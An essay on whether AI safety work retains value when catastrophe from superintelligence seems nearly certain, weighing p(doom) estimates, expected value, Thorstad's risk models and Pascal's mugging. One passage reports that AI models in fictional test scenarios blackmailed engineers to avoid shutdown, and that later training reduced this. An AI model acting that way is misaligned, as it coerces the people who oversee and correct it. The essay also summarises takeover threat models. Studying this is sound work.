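# The value of AI safety work when catastrophe looks nearly certain

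## What it means to say catastrophe is nearly certain

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of the field deals with the worst case, in which a superintelligence, an AI more capable than any human at nearly everything, kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future. Many people who work on the problem think this could happen. A smaller group thinks it is nearly certain, and some of them still work to prevent it. Whether it makes sense for them to do so is a separate question from whether they are right about the danger.

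A researcher who has spent years on AI safety might now put humanity's chance of surviving AI at 1%. The researcher could keep going, move to a problem where success is more likely, or quit and spend the remaining time with family. Whether such a low chance is a reason to quit depends on how much the work would change it, which the researcher can't tell from the 1% estimate alone.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes close to being a real example of someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. MIRI is a nonprofit that has spent years working on how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he stopped saving for retirement about ten years ago because he expects that AI will probably kill everyone first. He also said that he does everything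 he can to prevent that outcome and does not think it is inevitable.

### Probability, value and odds

The researcher in the example has a p(doom), or "probability of doom", of 99%. Here p(doom) means one person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. Survival probability is one minus p(doom), so a world where people live on but have permanently lost control does not count as survival. Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization.

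One can compare actions with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers applied this to a colleague, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced a move into AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. (This figure is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point.) The starting probability doesn't affect the result, so going from 99% to 98.9% saves as many expected lives as going from 20% to 19.9%.

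Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of effort, given the effort people are already making. Write p(e) for the survival probability when total effort is e, and V for how much better survival is than catastrophe. Then

marginal value = V × [p(e + 1) − p(e)].

The term in brackets is the difference between two probabilities. Someone can be quite sure that p(e) is 1% and have no idea how large that difference is. On this formula, a year of work that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 1.001% does exactly as much good as a year that raises it from 60% to 60.001%.

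Percentages are clumsy near 0 and 100, so writers on this subject often use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 1% chance is odds of 1:99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, measured in bits when the base is 2. A survival probability p has log odds of log₂(p / (1 − p)) bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

| Survival probability | Odds of survival | Log odds in bits | Survival probability after one more bit |
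|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −10.0 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1:99 | −6.6 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1:9 | −3.2 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 99% | 99:1 | +6.6 | 99.5% |

Two pessimists who put the chance of success at 0.1% and 1% differ by more than three bits of log odds, about the same gap as between 1% and 10%, though they sound much alike in conversation. One extra bit adds about one percentage point for the researcher at 1% but nearly seventeen for someone at 50%. Bits are the natural unit if the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, where equal effort adds equal log odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, proposed counting progress in bits in a 2022 essay on "dying with dignity".

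### Two ways to arrive at 99%

A p(doom) is an average over the ways the world might be, and very different mixtures can have the same average.

A researcher who says "99% doom" may mean that the problem is about equally hard in every world they find plausible. Perhaps survival requires many lucky breaks, and just as many however the open scientific questions are resolved. Every plausible world is then a high-doom world, one where catastrophe is very likely whatever most people do, and each has about a 1% chance of avoiding it.

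Another researcher might think survival depends almost entirely on one unknown, which is whether anyone can make a superintelligence safe in the time available. Suppose this researcher thinks there is a 98% chance that nobody can, in which case nothing helps. In the remaining 2% of worlds, the problem is ordinary hard engineering, and the chance of survival is 50%. The overall chance of survival is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so this researcher also says 1%.

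One way to tell the two researchers apart is to ask how their estimates would change if they learned which world they were in. The first would still put the chance of survival at 1% whatever the answer, while the second would move to zero or 50%. The two readings lead to different conclusions about which work is worth doing, and a 99% estimate of catastrophe doesn't by itself show which one a researcher means.

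### Who thinks so, and who does not

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is at the high end of the estimates. In June 2026, in VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99.9%. Scribner gives his estimate as 99.99%, which makes the chance of survival ten times smaller. His estimate is so high because he thinks nobody can keep control of a superintelligence indefinitely.

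Yudkowsky's estimate is similar. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a syndicated New York Times profile from September 2025, opens with Yudkowsky putting the reporter's chance of dying by AI at 99.5%. He said this at their first meeting, so the figure may be older than the article, but it probably still reflects his view, since Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described his pessimism as stable since 2022. He is also still working. In September 2026, a year after he and Soares published a book on the danger, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's screen name) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

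In August 2025 Soares told The Times that the risk of extinction is "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). In October 2026 he told an interviewer that it was more than 50% likely that humanity does not have another decade. The lower figure does not necessarily mean he had become less pessimistic, because it covers only ten years and does not assume that current trends continue, whereas the 95% has no deadline.

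*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose writers include Yudkowsky and Soares, gives MIRI's reasons for expecting catastrophe. It argues that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The paper also argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Its last key point is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. So even the people most confident of catastrophe consider it nearly certain only if humanity builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

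Soares compares his confidence to watching someone play chess against Magnus Carlsen: he is sure Carlsen will win but not which piece will deliver mate. The physicist Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, rejects this kind of comparison, accepting that superintelligence is possible but disputing that it would kill us. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilization would take a long time, and that preparing a coordinated worldwide attack without being detected would be logistically impossible. In Kaveh's experience, extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. This is a fair complaint about many of them, but it applies less to permanent loss of control, which also counts as doom and might not require killing anybody.

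Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, also thinks the risk is low. He calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and argues that intelligent machines would have no built-in drive to preserve themselves.

Many well-known figures give estimates in between. Scribner reports 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and around 20% for Elon Musk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said 10–20% in August 2026 and added that people who give such numbers are reporting a gut feeling. In 2024, for example, he put his independent impression above 50% and lowered it to 10–20% only after allowing for what other people think. AI researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century.

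Some of the newer middling estimates are more alarming than they look because they come with short deadlines. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (trying to give AI systems the goals their makers intend), wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement, or collateral damage such as a major war.

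Putting these numbers on one scale is therefore a bit misleading. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts them by the reasoning behind them. The groups range from people who think outside control of AI systems will suffice, to those who think the problem is serious but solvable with effort, to those who think outside control is inadequate, to those who think alignment is unsolvable. This grouping is more informative than the percentages because the groups disagree about something one could investigate. The economist Tim Harford goes further in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), where he treats the figure as a number people make up to avoid the complications.

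### Whether the exact number matters

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, argues that rough estimates are enough for deciding what to do. Nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each seem to carry less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century, so a p(doom) of 1% is already enough to make AI the top priority, and a higher figure would not change that. The post also argues that a more precise estimate would not change the work much, because people should try as many things as possible, and quickly. It challenges readers to name a project that they would firmly exclude if p(doom) were 1–10% and include if it were 90–99%, or the reverse.

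One commenter on the post, who works on setting priorities, would rather have robust and widely credible risk figures than billions of dollars for risk reduction. Budgets depend on such figures, and so can whether an action is good or bad. A government that fears a rival's AI more than it fears an accident will race, and whether racing is prudent or suicidal depends on the size of the accident risk. The post's author answered that, in a perfect world, even a 1% risk of extinction would make everyone very cautious. That may be true, but the commenter was describing how companies and governments actually choose, and for them the objection seems right. The post holds up better for a single safety researcher choosing between projects.

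Another reply, more relevant to the researcher at 1%, was that the size of a risk does not show that working on it is worthwhile, because the value of the work also depends on how much one can change the risk. The author agreed, and knew of no work that tried to estimate directly how much different projects reduce p(doom). The author also claimed that cutting p(doom) from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, would make the expected value of the future ten times greater. This is true only of the second cut, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, a gain of a tenth. The two cuts are still equal in percentage points (nine each) and in bits (about three and a half each), so the comparison holds on the measures that matter for marginal value.

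### Evidence from 2026 on the premise

Evidence on whether the pessimists are right has come in on both sides this year. Earlier research had found that AI models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, on the quite different task of advising people on ethical dilemmas reduced their misbehaviour on this test to about zero. Anthropic's post on the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on the test, where an earlier one did so up to 96% of the time. Good conduct carried over to a new situation, though the situation was a fictional test and the models were far short of superintelligence. News from inside the laboratories is less comforting.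 *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that drew on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer think it safe to release their strongest internal models. Thinking a model unfit for release is much weaker than expecting extinction, and the employees disagree about the remedy. Some believe the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

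## What one percentage point of survival is worth

Raising humanity's chance of surviving AI from 1% to 2% does as much good as raising it from 50% to 51%, if survival is equally valuable in both cases. When survival has value V and catastrophe has value zero, raising the chance of survival by Δp adds V·Δp in expected value, whatever the chance was to begin with.

Suppose humanity survives only if a ball drawn at random from an urn of a hundred is white. Repainting one black ball white changes the outcome only if that ball is drawn, and the chance of that is one in a hundred whether the urn started with one white ball or fifty.

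This still feels wrong to many people, because the first gain doubles humanity's chances and the second is only a small proportional increase. Human senses work in a similar way. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the Weber–Fechner law, under which the felt intensity of light or sound grows roughly with the logarithm of its physical intensity. Someone who senses probabilities like this will notice ratios more than differences. But a ratio is a poor measure of the good done. Going from one in a billion to two in a billion is also a doubling, and hardly anyone would pay as much for it as for going from 1% to 2%. Some pessimists feel the opposite, that an extra point is wasted when humanity will almost certainly die anyway. But the repainted ball in the urn is just as likely to be drawn when most of the others are black.

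A percentage point of survival is worth a great deal even in ordinary money. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to a series of essays on the future uses this figure to calculate that a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country is worth over $1 trillion to Americans. At that rate, a full point would be worth over $10 trillion.

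All this assumes equal gains. Whether a point is harder to gain at 1% than at 50% is a separate question. Philosophers have attacked the other condition, that V is the same in both worlds. The assumption that catastrophe has exactly zero value matters less. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that a takeover might leave people alive, though probably with a much worse future. If so, V is somewhat smaller, but equal gains are still worth the same as long as V is smaller by the same amount in both worlds.

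### If the danger never goes away

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that pessimism lowers the value of reducing existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or some equally permanent ruin from any cause. He accepts expected value reasoning and does not discount future people, so someone can't dismiss his argument merely by caring more about the long term.

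Thorstad starts from a simple model by another philosopher, Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value comes after extinction. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

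If the risk is 20% per century, Thorstad's example of pessimism, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and doesn't affect the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total. The project is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, whatever r is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v.

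The result is worse for the pessimist when measured in percentage points, because one point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which falls as r rises. When r is 0.1%, the rate is 10v per point, though only a tenth of a point is left to remove. A point is worth 0.05v when r is 20% and about 0.01v when r is 99%, which is roughly one year of life for everyone on Earth.

That is still about eight billion years of human life, and by Gowers's arithmetic a one-point gain in the chance of survival saves more than 80 million people in expectation. Thorstad grants that some work on existential risk might be worth doing for the sake of people already alive. He disputes the stronger claim that such work has astronomical value because so many people might live later. Someone who works on AI safety mainly to protect people alive today can accept his whole model and continue.

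Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of safety work far more for the optimist than for the pessimist, because the optimist expects humanity to reach the distant centuries where most of the value is. If a century's value grows in proportion to how far off it is, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at a risk of 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the distance, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. The total becomes infinite if value grows exponentially and fast enough to outpace the risk, but Thorstad finds endless exponential growth implausible. At about 2% growth a year, income per person would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

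Permanent reductions in risk also help less than one might hope. If the risk starts at 20% per century, a project that cut it by a tenth in every future century would be worth five-ninths of v, and one that cut it by nine-tenths would be worth 45v.

### If the danger passes

Thorstad's simple model uses the same risk for this century and every later one. But someone can think that AI will very probably kill everyone this century without thinking that survivors would face the same threat in the next. If this century's risk is r₀ and the risk in each later century is r₁, the future is worth (1 − r₀) × v/r₁, and lowering r₀ by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r₁. The value of a point then doesn't depend on this century's risk, so the original claim holds again, with V equal to v/r₁.

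| Risk this century | Value of one point if the same risk continues forever | Value of one point if later risk is 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1v | 10v |
| 20% | 0.05v | 10v |
| 50% | 0.02v | 10v |
| 99% | 0.01v | 10v |

For someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely, the value of one percentage point of survival differs by a factor of about a thousand depending on what happens after this century. The "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that risk is high now but will be very low if humanity gets through this period. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical value of reducing risk, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

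His general formula shows why. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe,

where V_safe = v(1 − r₁)/r₁ is the value of a future at the low risk. The first part is always less than v, so an astronomical value has to come from the second. That part shrinks with each extra dangerous century, because humanity must survive those too. With a risk of 20% during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut is worth 16v if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. (The paper's text gives 160v for the first case, but its own formula and table give 16v.)

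Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should go to great lengths to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and would do better to make the remaining time pleasant.

How long the danger lasts matters even more when the risk is 99% per century. If that risk lasts two centuries rather than one, a percentage point of survival gained in the first century is worth about 0.11v instead of 10v, because a world saved in the first century still has a 99% chance of perishing in the second.

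Most people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe think of the danger as one short period. On MIRI's account, a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone, so humanity never faces a second one. But how long the danger lasts depends on how humanity survives. If it builds a superintelligence that works as intended, the danger may be over. If it survives because a treaty stops AI development, the danger lasts as long as somebody could still break the treaty, which could be a long time unless people use that time to make AI safe. A percentage point of survival gained through a treaty might therefore be worth less than one gained by solving the technical problem.

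### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Thorstad considers three other reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds each too weak. Humanity might become wiser and more united, but a country with 5% of the world's population would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce risk if it cared about everyone. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests, but that model treats consumption as the source of risk, while the pessimists mostly fear new technology. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid but would do little against a hostile superintelligence.

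He leaves AI's own role to a footnote because he considers it too large a subject for the paper, but it is the most important case for people who expect catastrophe from AI. David Bernard, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, partly because aligned AI would block misaligned AI and many other threats. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a plausible way to make such protection last: an AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload old versions to check that its goals had not changed.

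Bernard's own report is more skeptical. It lists 18 premises that a strong version of the argument might need, several of them about what happens after alignment succeeds. Aligned AI would have to prevent wars and engineered pandemics as well as stop rival AI systems, which might take more surveillance than people would accept. It would have to stay aligned indefinitely and out of the hands of anyone who would misuse it. There would also have to be no unforeseen fatal dangers. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the argument would have a 0.56% chance of being sound.

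That figure is too low, as Bernard partly concedes, because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary. It also doesn't apply to someone who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, since they have accepted the premises that the danger is high now. Five of the 18 premises concern whether aligned AI would remove the remaining risks. If each has a 75% chance of being true, and we still treat them as independent, the chance that all five hold is about 24%.

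Nielsen (2025) raises a more basic objection in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers, including the power to create other dangerous technologies, and that this danger exists even if no AI escapes control. An AI that does what people ask could make it easier for some of them to cause a catastrophe. If Nielsen is right, solving alignment would remove one danger but leave another, and might bring it sooner. Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis then have to explain who would control the aligned AI and how they would stop everyone else, and the answers so far are sketchy.

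Still, the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that humanity will never reduce the risk to almost nothing. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose someone who puts this century's risk at 99% thinks that, if humanity survives, there is a 10% chance that later risk falls to 0.1% per century and a 90% chance that it stays at 99%. One percentage point of survival is then worth about 1v, a hundred times its value under constant risk.

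*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, argues that when later risk is uncertain, one should average the values of the possible futures rather than their risks. If later risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century, the average risk is about 10%, which would make survival worth about 10v. But the two futures are worth 5v and 1,000v, so their average value is about 500v. Nearly all of that comes from the low-risk future, even though it is no more likely than the other. This seems a good reply to anyone who treats constant high risk as the default, though it requires some reason to think the low figure has a real chance of being right.

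Averages like these may also not exist. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the future's value that has no defined expected value. In that case, V·Δp is undefined at both 1% and 50%, and expected value theory alone can't rank any of the options people actually have.

### Whether a narrow escape leads to as good a future

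A future can also be long but not very good. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates the value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives this century by how good the future would be if it does, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. He puts the chance of survival at over 80% and the value given survival at under 10% of that best.

If the chance of survival is 80% and the quality of the future given survival is 10%, one more point of survival adds 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future, while one more point of quality adds 0.8%. MacAskill concludes that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as survival itself. But for a pessimist who puts the chance of survival at 1%, a point of survival still adds 0.1%, while a point of quality adds only 0.01%, so the main alternative to survival work loses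 nearly all of its value.

The calculation so far holds quality fixed at 10%. MacAskill suspects that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly led, and so to have a worse future. The *Supplement* gives an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, the future would have 19% of its potential value, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, the future would have 1% of its potential value, and the risk is 38%. The average quality is 10%. But if someone averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that this is the badly run world, so the expected quality is 1.9% and the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it would be at the average quality.

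The size of this drop depends on how the project prevents catastrophe. The drop above assumes a project that prevents a fixed share of catastrophes, and the badly run world has nineteen times as many to prevent. If a project instead adds one percentage point of survival in whichever world it is in, it is equally likely to save either one, and the expected quality stays at 10%. The drop would also be small for someone who started out 99% sure of catastrophe, because they would learn little from finding out that it was coming.

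V may still differ between a world with a 1% chance of survival and one with a 50% chance, depending on why the first world's chances are so low. If companies and governments are reckless, the survivors will probably live with reckless institutions, which lowers V. If the technical problem is simply very hard, low odds are little evidence about the institutions. Forethought describes a case in which the more dangerous world has the better future. If AI can in principle get far more out of each unit of computing power than it does now, a takeover is more likely, but the same efficiency would let a surviving civilization create more value. The *Supplement* judges the link between danger and bad institutions to be stronger than this effect but calls that judgment debatable.

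A LessWrong post, *focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, considers the case where the chance of doom is 99%. If the expected course of events leads to extinction, survivors probably live in a world where something strange happened, such as an AI-enabled coup, terrorist attacks on data centres, or a collapse of civilization. Such futures are hard to predict and differ greatly from one another. Whatever upheaval saved humanity may also have undone earlier work on improving its institutions. A surviving world could be ordinary in other respects if, for example, survival depended only on the random starting values of one AI training run. The post treats the stranger worlds as more likely, and concludes that pessimists should work on survival.

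That is a reasonable conclusion about what to work on, but it does not show that a percentage point of survival is worth the same at 1% as at 50%. A future that begins with a coup or a collapse could well be worse than one that begins with a successful treaty, and it would be surprising if the differences cancelled out. But nobody has shown that these differences make the pessimist's V smaller by anything close to a factor of a thousand, which is the gap between the two assumptions about later risk.

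Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* suggests that the quality of the future might already be mostly settled, for good or ill, which is another reason to work on survival. This possibility makes work on improving quality look about half as promising as before. The article also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that when several factors multiply, someone working on one should act as if they were optimistic about the others. A safety researcher would then plan mainly for worlds where survivors go on to do well, because preventing catastrophe achieves most there.

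Some ways of raising the chance of survival also change the quality of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects. If an action raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from P to P′ and changes the value of the future given survival from K to K′, its total effect is

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

The first part is the gain from survival, and the second is the gain or loss in quality. The paper's example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make all future civilization 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. The future is worth 0.99K without this government and 0.95K with it, so the government is a bad idea.

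If survival instead starts at 1% and the world government raises it to 2%, the value of the future nearly doubles, from 0.01K to 0.019K, even with the permanent 5% loss of quality. The trade breaks even when survival starts at 19%, since a 20% chance of a future worth 0.95K is also worth 0.19K. The trade is worth making only if survival starts below 19%. Two people who agree on the value of a percentage point of survival can therefore disagree about whether to accept a world government in exchange for one, because one of them is more pessimistic about AI.

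## When the chance of making a difference is very small

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves more than 80 million lives in expectation, but a single researcher is unlikely to raise it that much. A career in AI safety might change humanity's chances by one in a million, one in a billion, or not at all. A researcher who puts the chance of survival at 1% can agree that survival is enormously valuable and still suspect that something is wrong with the expected-value calculation, because it implies they should spend their career on something that will almost certainly make no difference.

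The best-known version of the trick is Pascal's mugging, which EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces to a blog post by Yudkowsky. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, even a minute chance that he is telling the truth means you should pay, according to expected value theory. Most people find this absurd. Pascal's original wager, about belief in God, relied on an infinite reward, while the mugging needs only a very large finite number.

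### The chance that you change the outcome

People who hear AI safety called a Pascal's mugging often answer that it can't be one, because doom is likely. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains why this answer fails. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a "bajillion", but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. He adds that this can't be a mugging, because the chance of hell is 50%.

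The stranger is right about the 50%, but whether to give him the wallet depends instead on the probability that your paying makes the difference between everyone going to heaven and everyone going to hell. Similarly, a researcher can't tell from a p(doom) of 99% whether their own work is a Pascal's mugging.

Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference is higher than one in a bajillion. The outcome is still unsettled, and his readers are at most about four social connections away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. These points make one in a bajillion look far too low, but they don't give a better estimate, because plenty of people are similarly close to a president and have no influence on policy.

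One reader replied that the stranger in the alley either helps or does nothing, whereas people who work on AI safety may also cause the catastrophe. Most of them believe that some respected projects in the field raise the risk, but they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that both probabilities count. If a project has three chances in a million of averting doom and two in a million of causing it, the net gain is one in a million, and a modest error in either estimate could mean that the project raises the risk overall. For many projects, this seems a more serious worry than the small chance of making a difference.

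One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Thornley's post defended the answer that Thornley attacks. The commenter argued that people who give it are usually talking about what a society should do, and that a government or the whole world could plainly do a lot about the risk. Thornley agreed about governments, but thought the claim that an individual could do a lot was too doubtful to leave unstated.

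Another commenter made a better argument for individuals, which is that small contributions add up. If 10,000 people could each raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, together they would raise it by one percentage point. If they all refuse because one in a million seems too small to bother with, that increase is lost.

A one-in-a-million chance is also less unusual than it sounds. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that people routinely insure against risks of that size or act to prevent them, as in aviation safety. A skeptic who replied to Thornley was not persuaded by comparisons with voting and cancer research, arguing that voters also help to maintain democracy, whoever wins, and that cancer researchers see real breakthroughs every year. In AI safety, the skeptic said, it is harder to make a difference and harder to know whether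 you have made one. That is true, and the difficulty of knowing is a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own effect, including a very low one.

### A small share of a fair chance

Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", has always denied that his own work depends on that kind of reasoning. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, written years before his essay on dying with dignity, he wrote that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. (A commenter agreed, and put the failure rate at 9,999 in 10,000.)

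A reader asked Yudkowsky whether this ruled out giving $100 to MIRI, since $100 could only raise MIRI's chance of success by a tiny amount. He said it did not, because the same is true of each extra dollar given to any large project that either succeeds or fails. If the project as a whole has a serious chance, each dollar is an ordinary contribution to a reasonable bet. The reasoning becomes Pascalian when the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny chance of working and someone uses the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether the next dollar should go elsewhere.

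Yudkowsky also warned against manufacturing tiny probabilities. In the late 1930s the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when his colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, he said he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky thinks the estimate itself was too low, because nothing in known physics made a chain reaction unlikely. People often arrive at tiny probabilities by listing every step that must go right, multiplying the probabilities, and leaving out other ways to succeed. A researcher who estimates their own influence like this (the paper must be good, the right person must read it, that person must act on it) will nearly always get a number close to zero.

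Yudkowsky's distinction works for someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance, but it is harder for him to rely on now that he puts the chance of doom at about 99.5%. In the comments on the earlier essay, he said he was usually fine with ignoring a one-off probability of 0.1% and would be uneasy about building his life around even a 10% one. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech published by Secular Solstice, applies this reasoning to the pessimists, who used to insist that AI risk was not a Pascal's mugging because the danger was likely. It argues that if the odds of survival are now minute, appealing to how good the future could be has the same form as the mugger's offer, except that it promises a utopia instead of threatening a massacre.

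In his essay, Yudkowsky says he ignores tiny probabilities because he expects to find another project with a larger chance of an equally large effect. If every route to survival is unlikely, there is no such project. He also rejects any rule that would doom a planet that really was in trouble, and "ignore everything below 1%" would do that on a planet whose best chance was 0.5%. This is a good reason to keep working at 0.5%, but it sets no lower limit, and *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* notes that there has been little discussion of where a principled limit would be.

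### Whether the far future should outweigh everything else

The same problem came up in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, where one commenter wrote that it would be more dignified to spend the remaining time on something else of value than to continue work one thinks futile. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, called this an arithmetic error. He argued that giving up might make sense if the long-term future were 10 or even 1,000 times as valuable as the next few years of our lives, but that the real ratio is far larger and people find it hard to feel the difference.

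Bensinger thought that some chances were too small to justify the work. If hard work raised the odds of survival from one in 10^(10¹⁰⁰) to five in 10^(10¹⁰⁰), it would obviously not be worth doing. But he thought that odds like 1 in 100, a number he said was arbitrary, were much too high to justify spending the remaining time watching Netflix instead.

An alignment researcher replied that utilitarianism and actual human values are "in different galaxies". The researcher would not accept a year of torture for an astronomically small increase in the chance of a good future, and would choose their own child over an intergalactic civilization they would never hear from. If the odds were as bad as Yudkowsky seemed to think, they might have given up alignment research, but they thought the odds were considerably better. Bensinger said he would accept the year of torture if it were certain to create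 ten planets of thriving civilizations. He felt less drawn to a tiny chance of creating a whole universe of them, but attributed this to an irrational attachment to certainty.

The two were partly arguing about different things, because a 1% chance isn't astronomically small. Someone can refuse the torture and still think that 1% is worth working for. They really disagree about whether people who aren't moved by distant civilizations are making a mistake. Bensinger conceded that he cares more about his family than about strangers, and he didn't show why caring more about the present than about the far future is less legitimate.

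### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the extreme version of Bensinger's position fanaticism. It holds that a gamble with any chance of success, however tiny, is better than a certain, modest good if the payoff is large enough. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) starts with a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to the first will buy bednets and certainly save one person from malaria. Donating it to the second will pay for research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A fanatic gives to the second, even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

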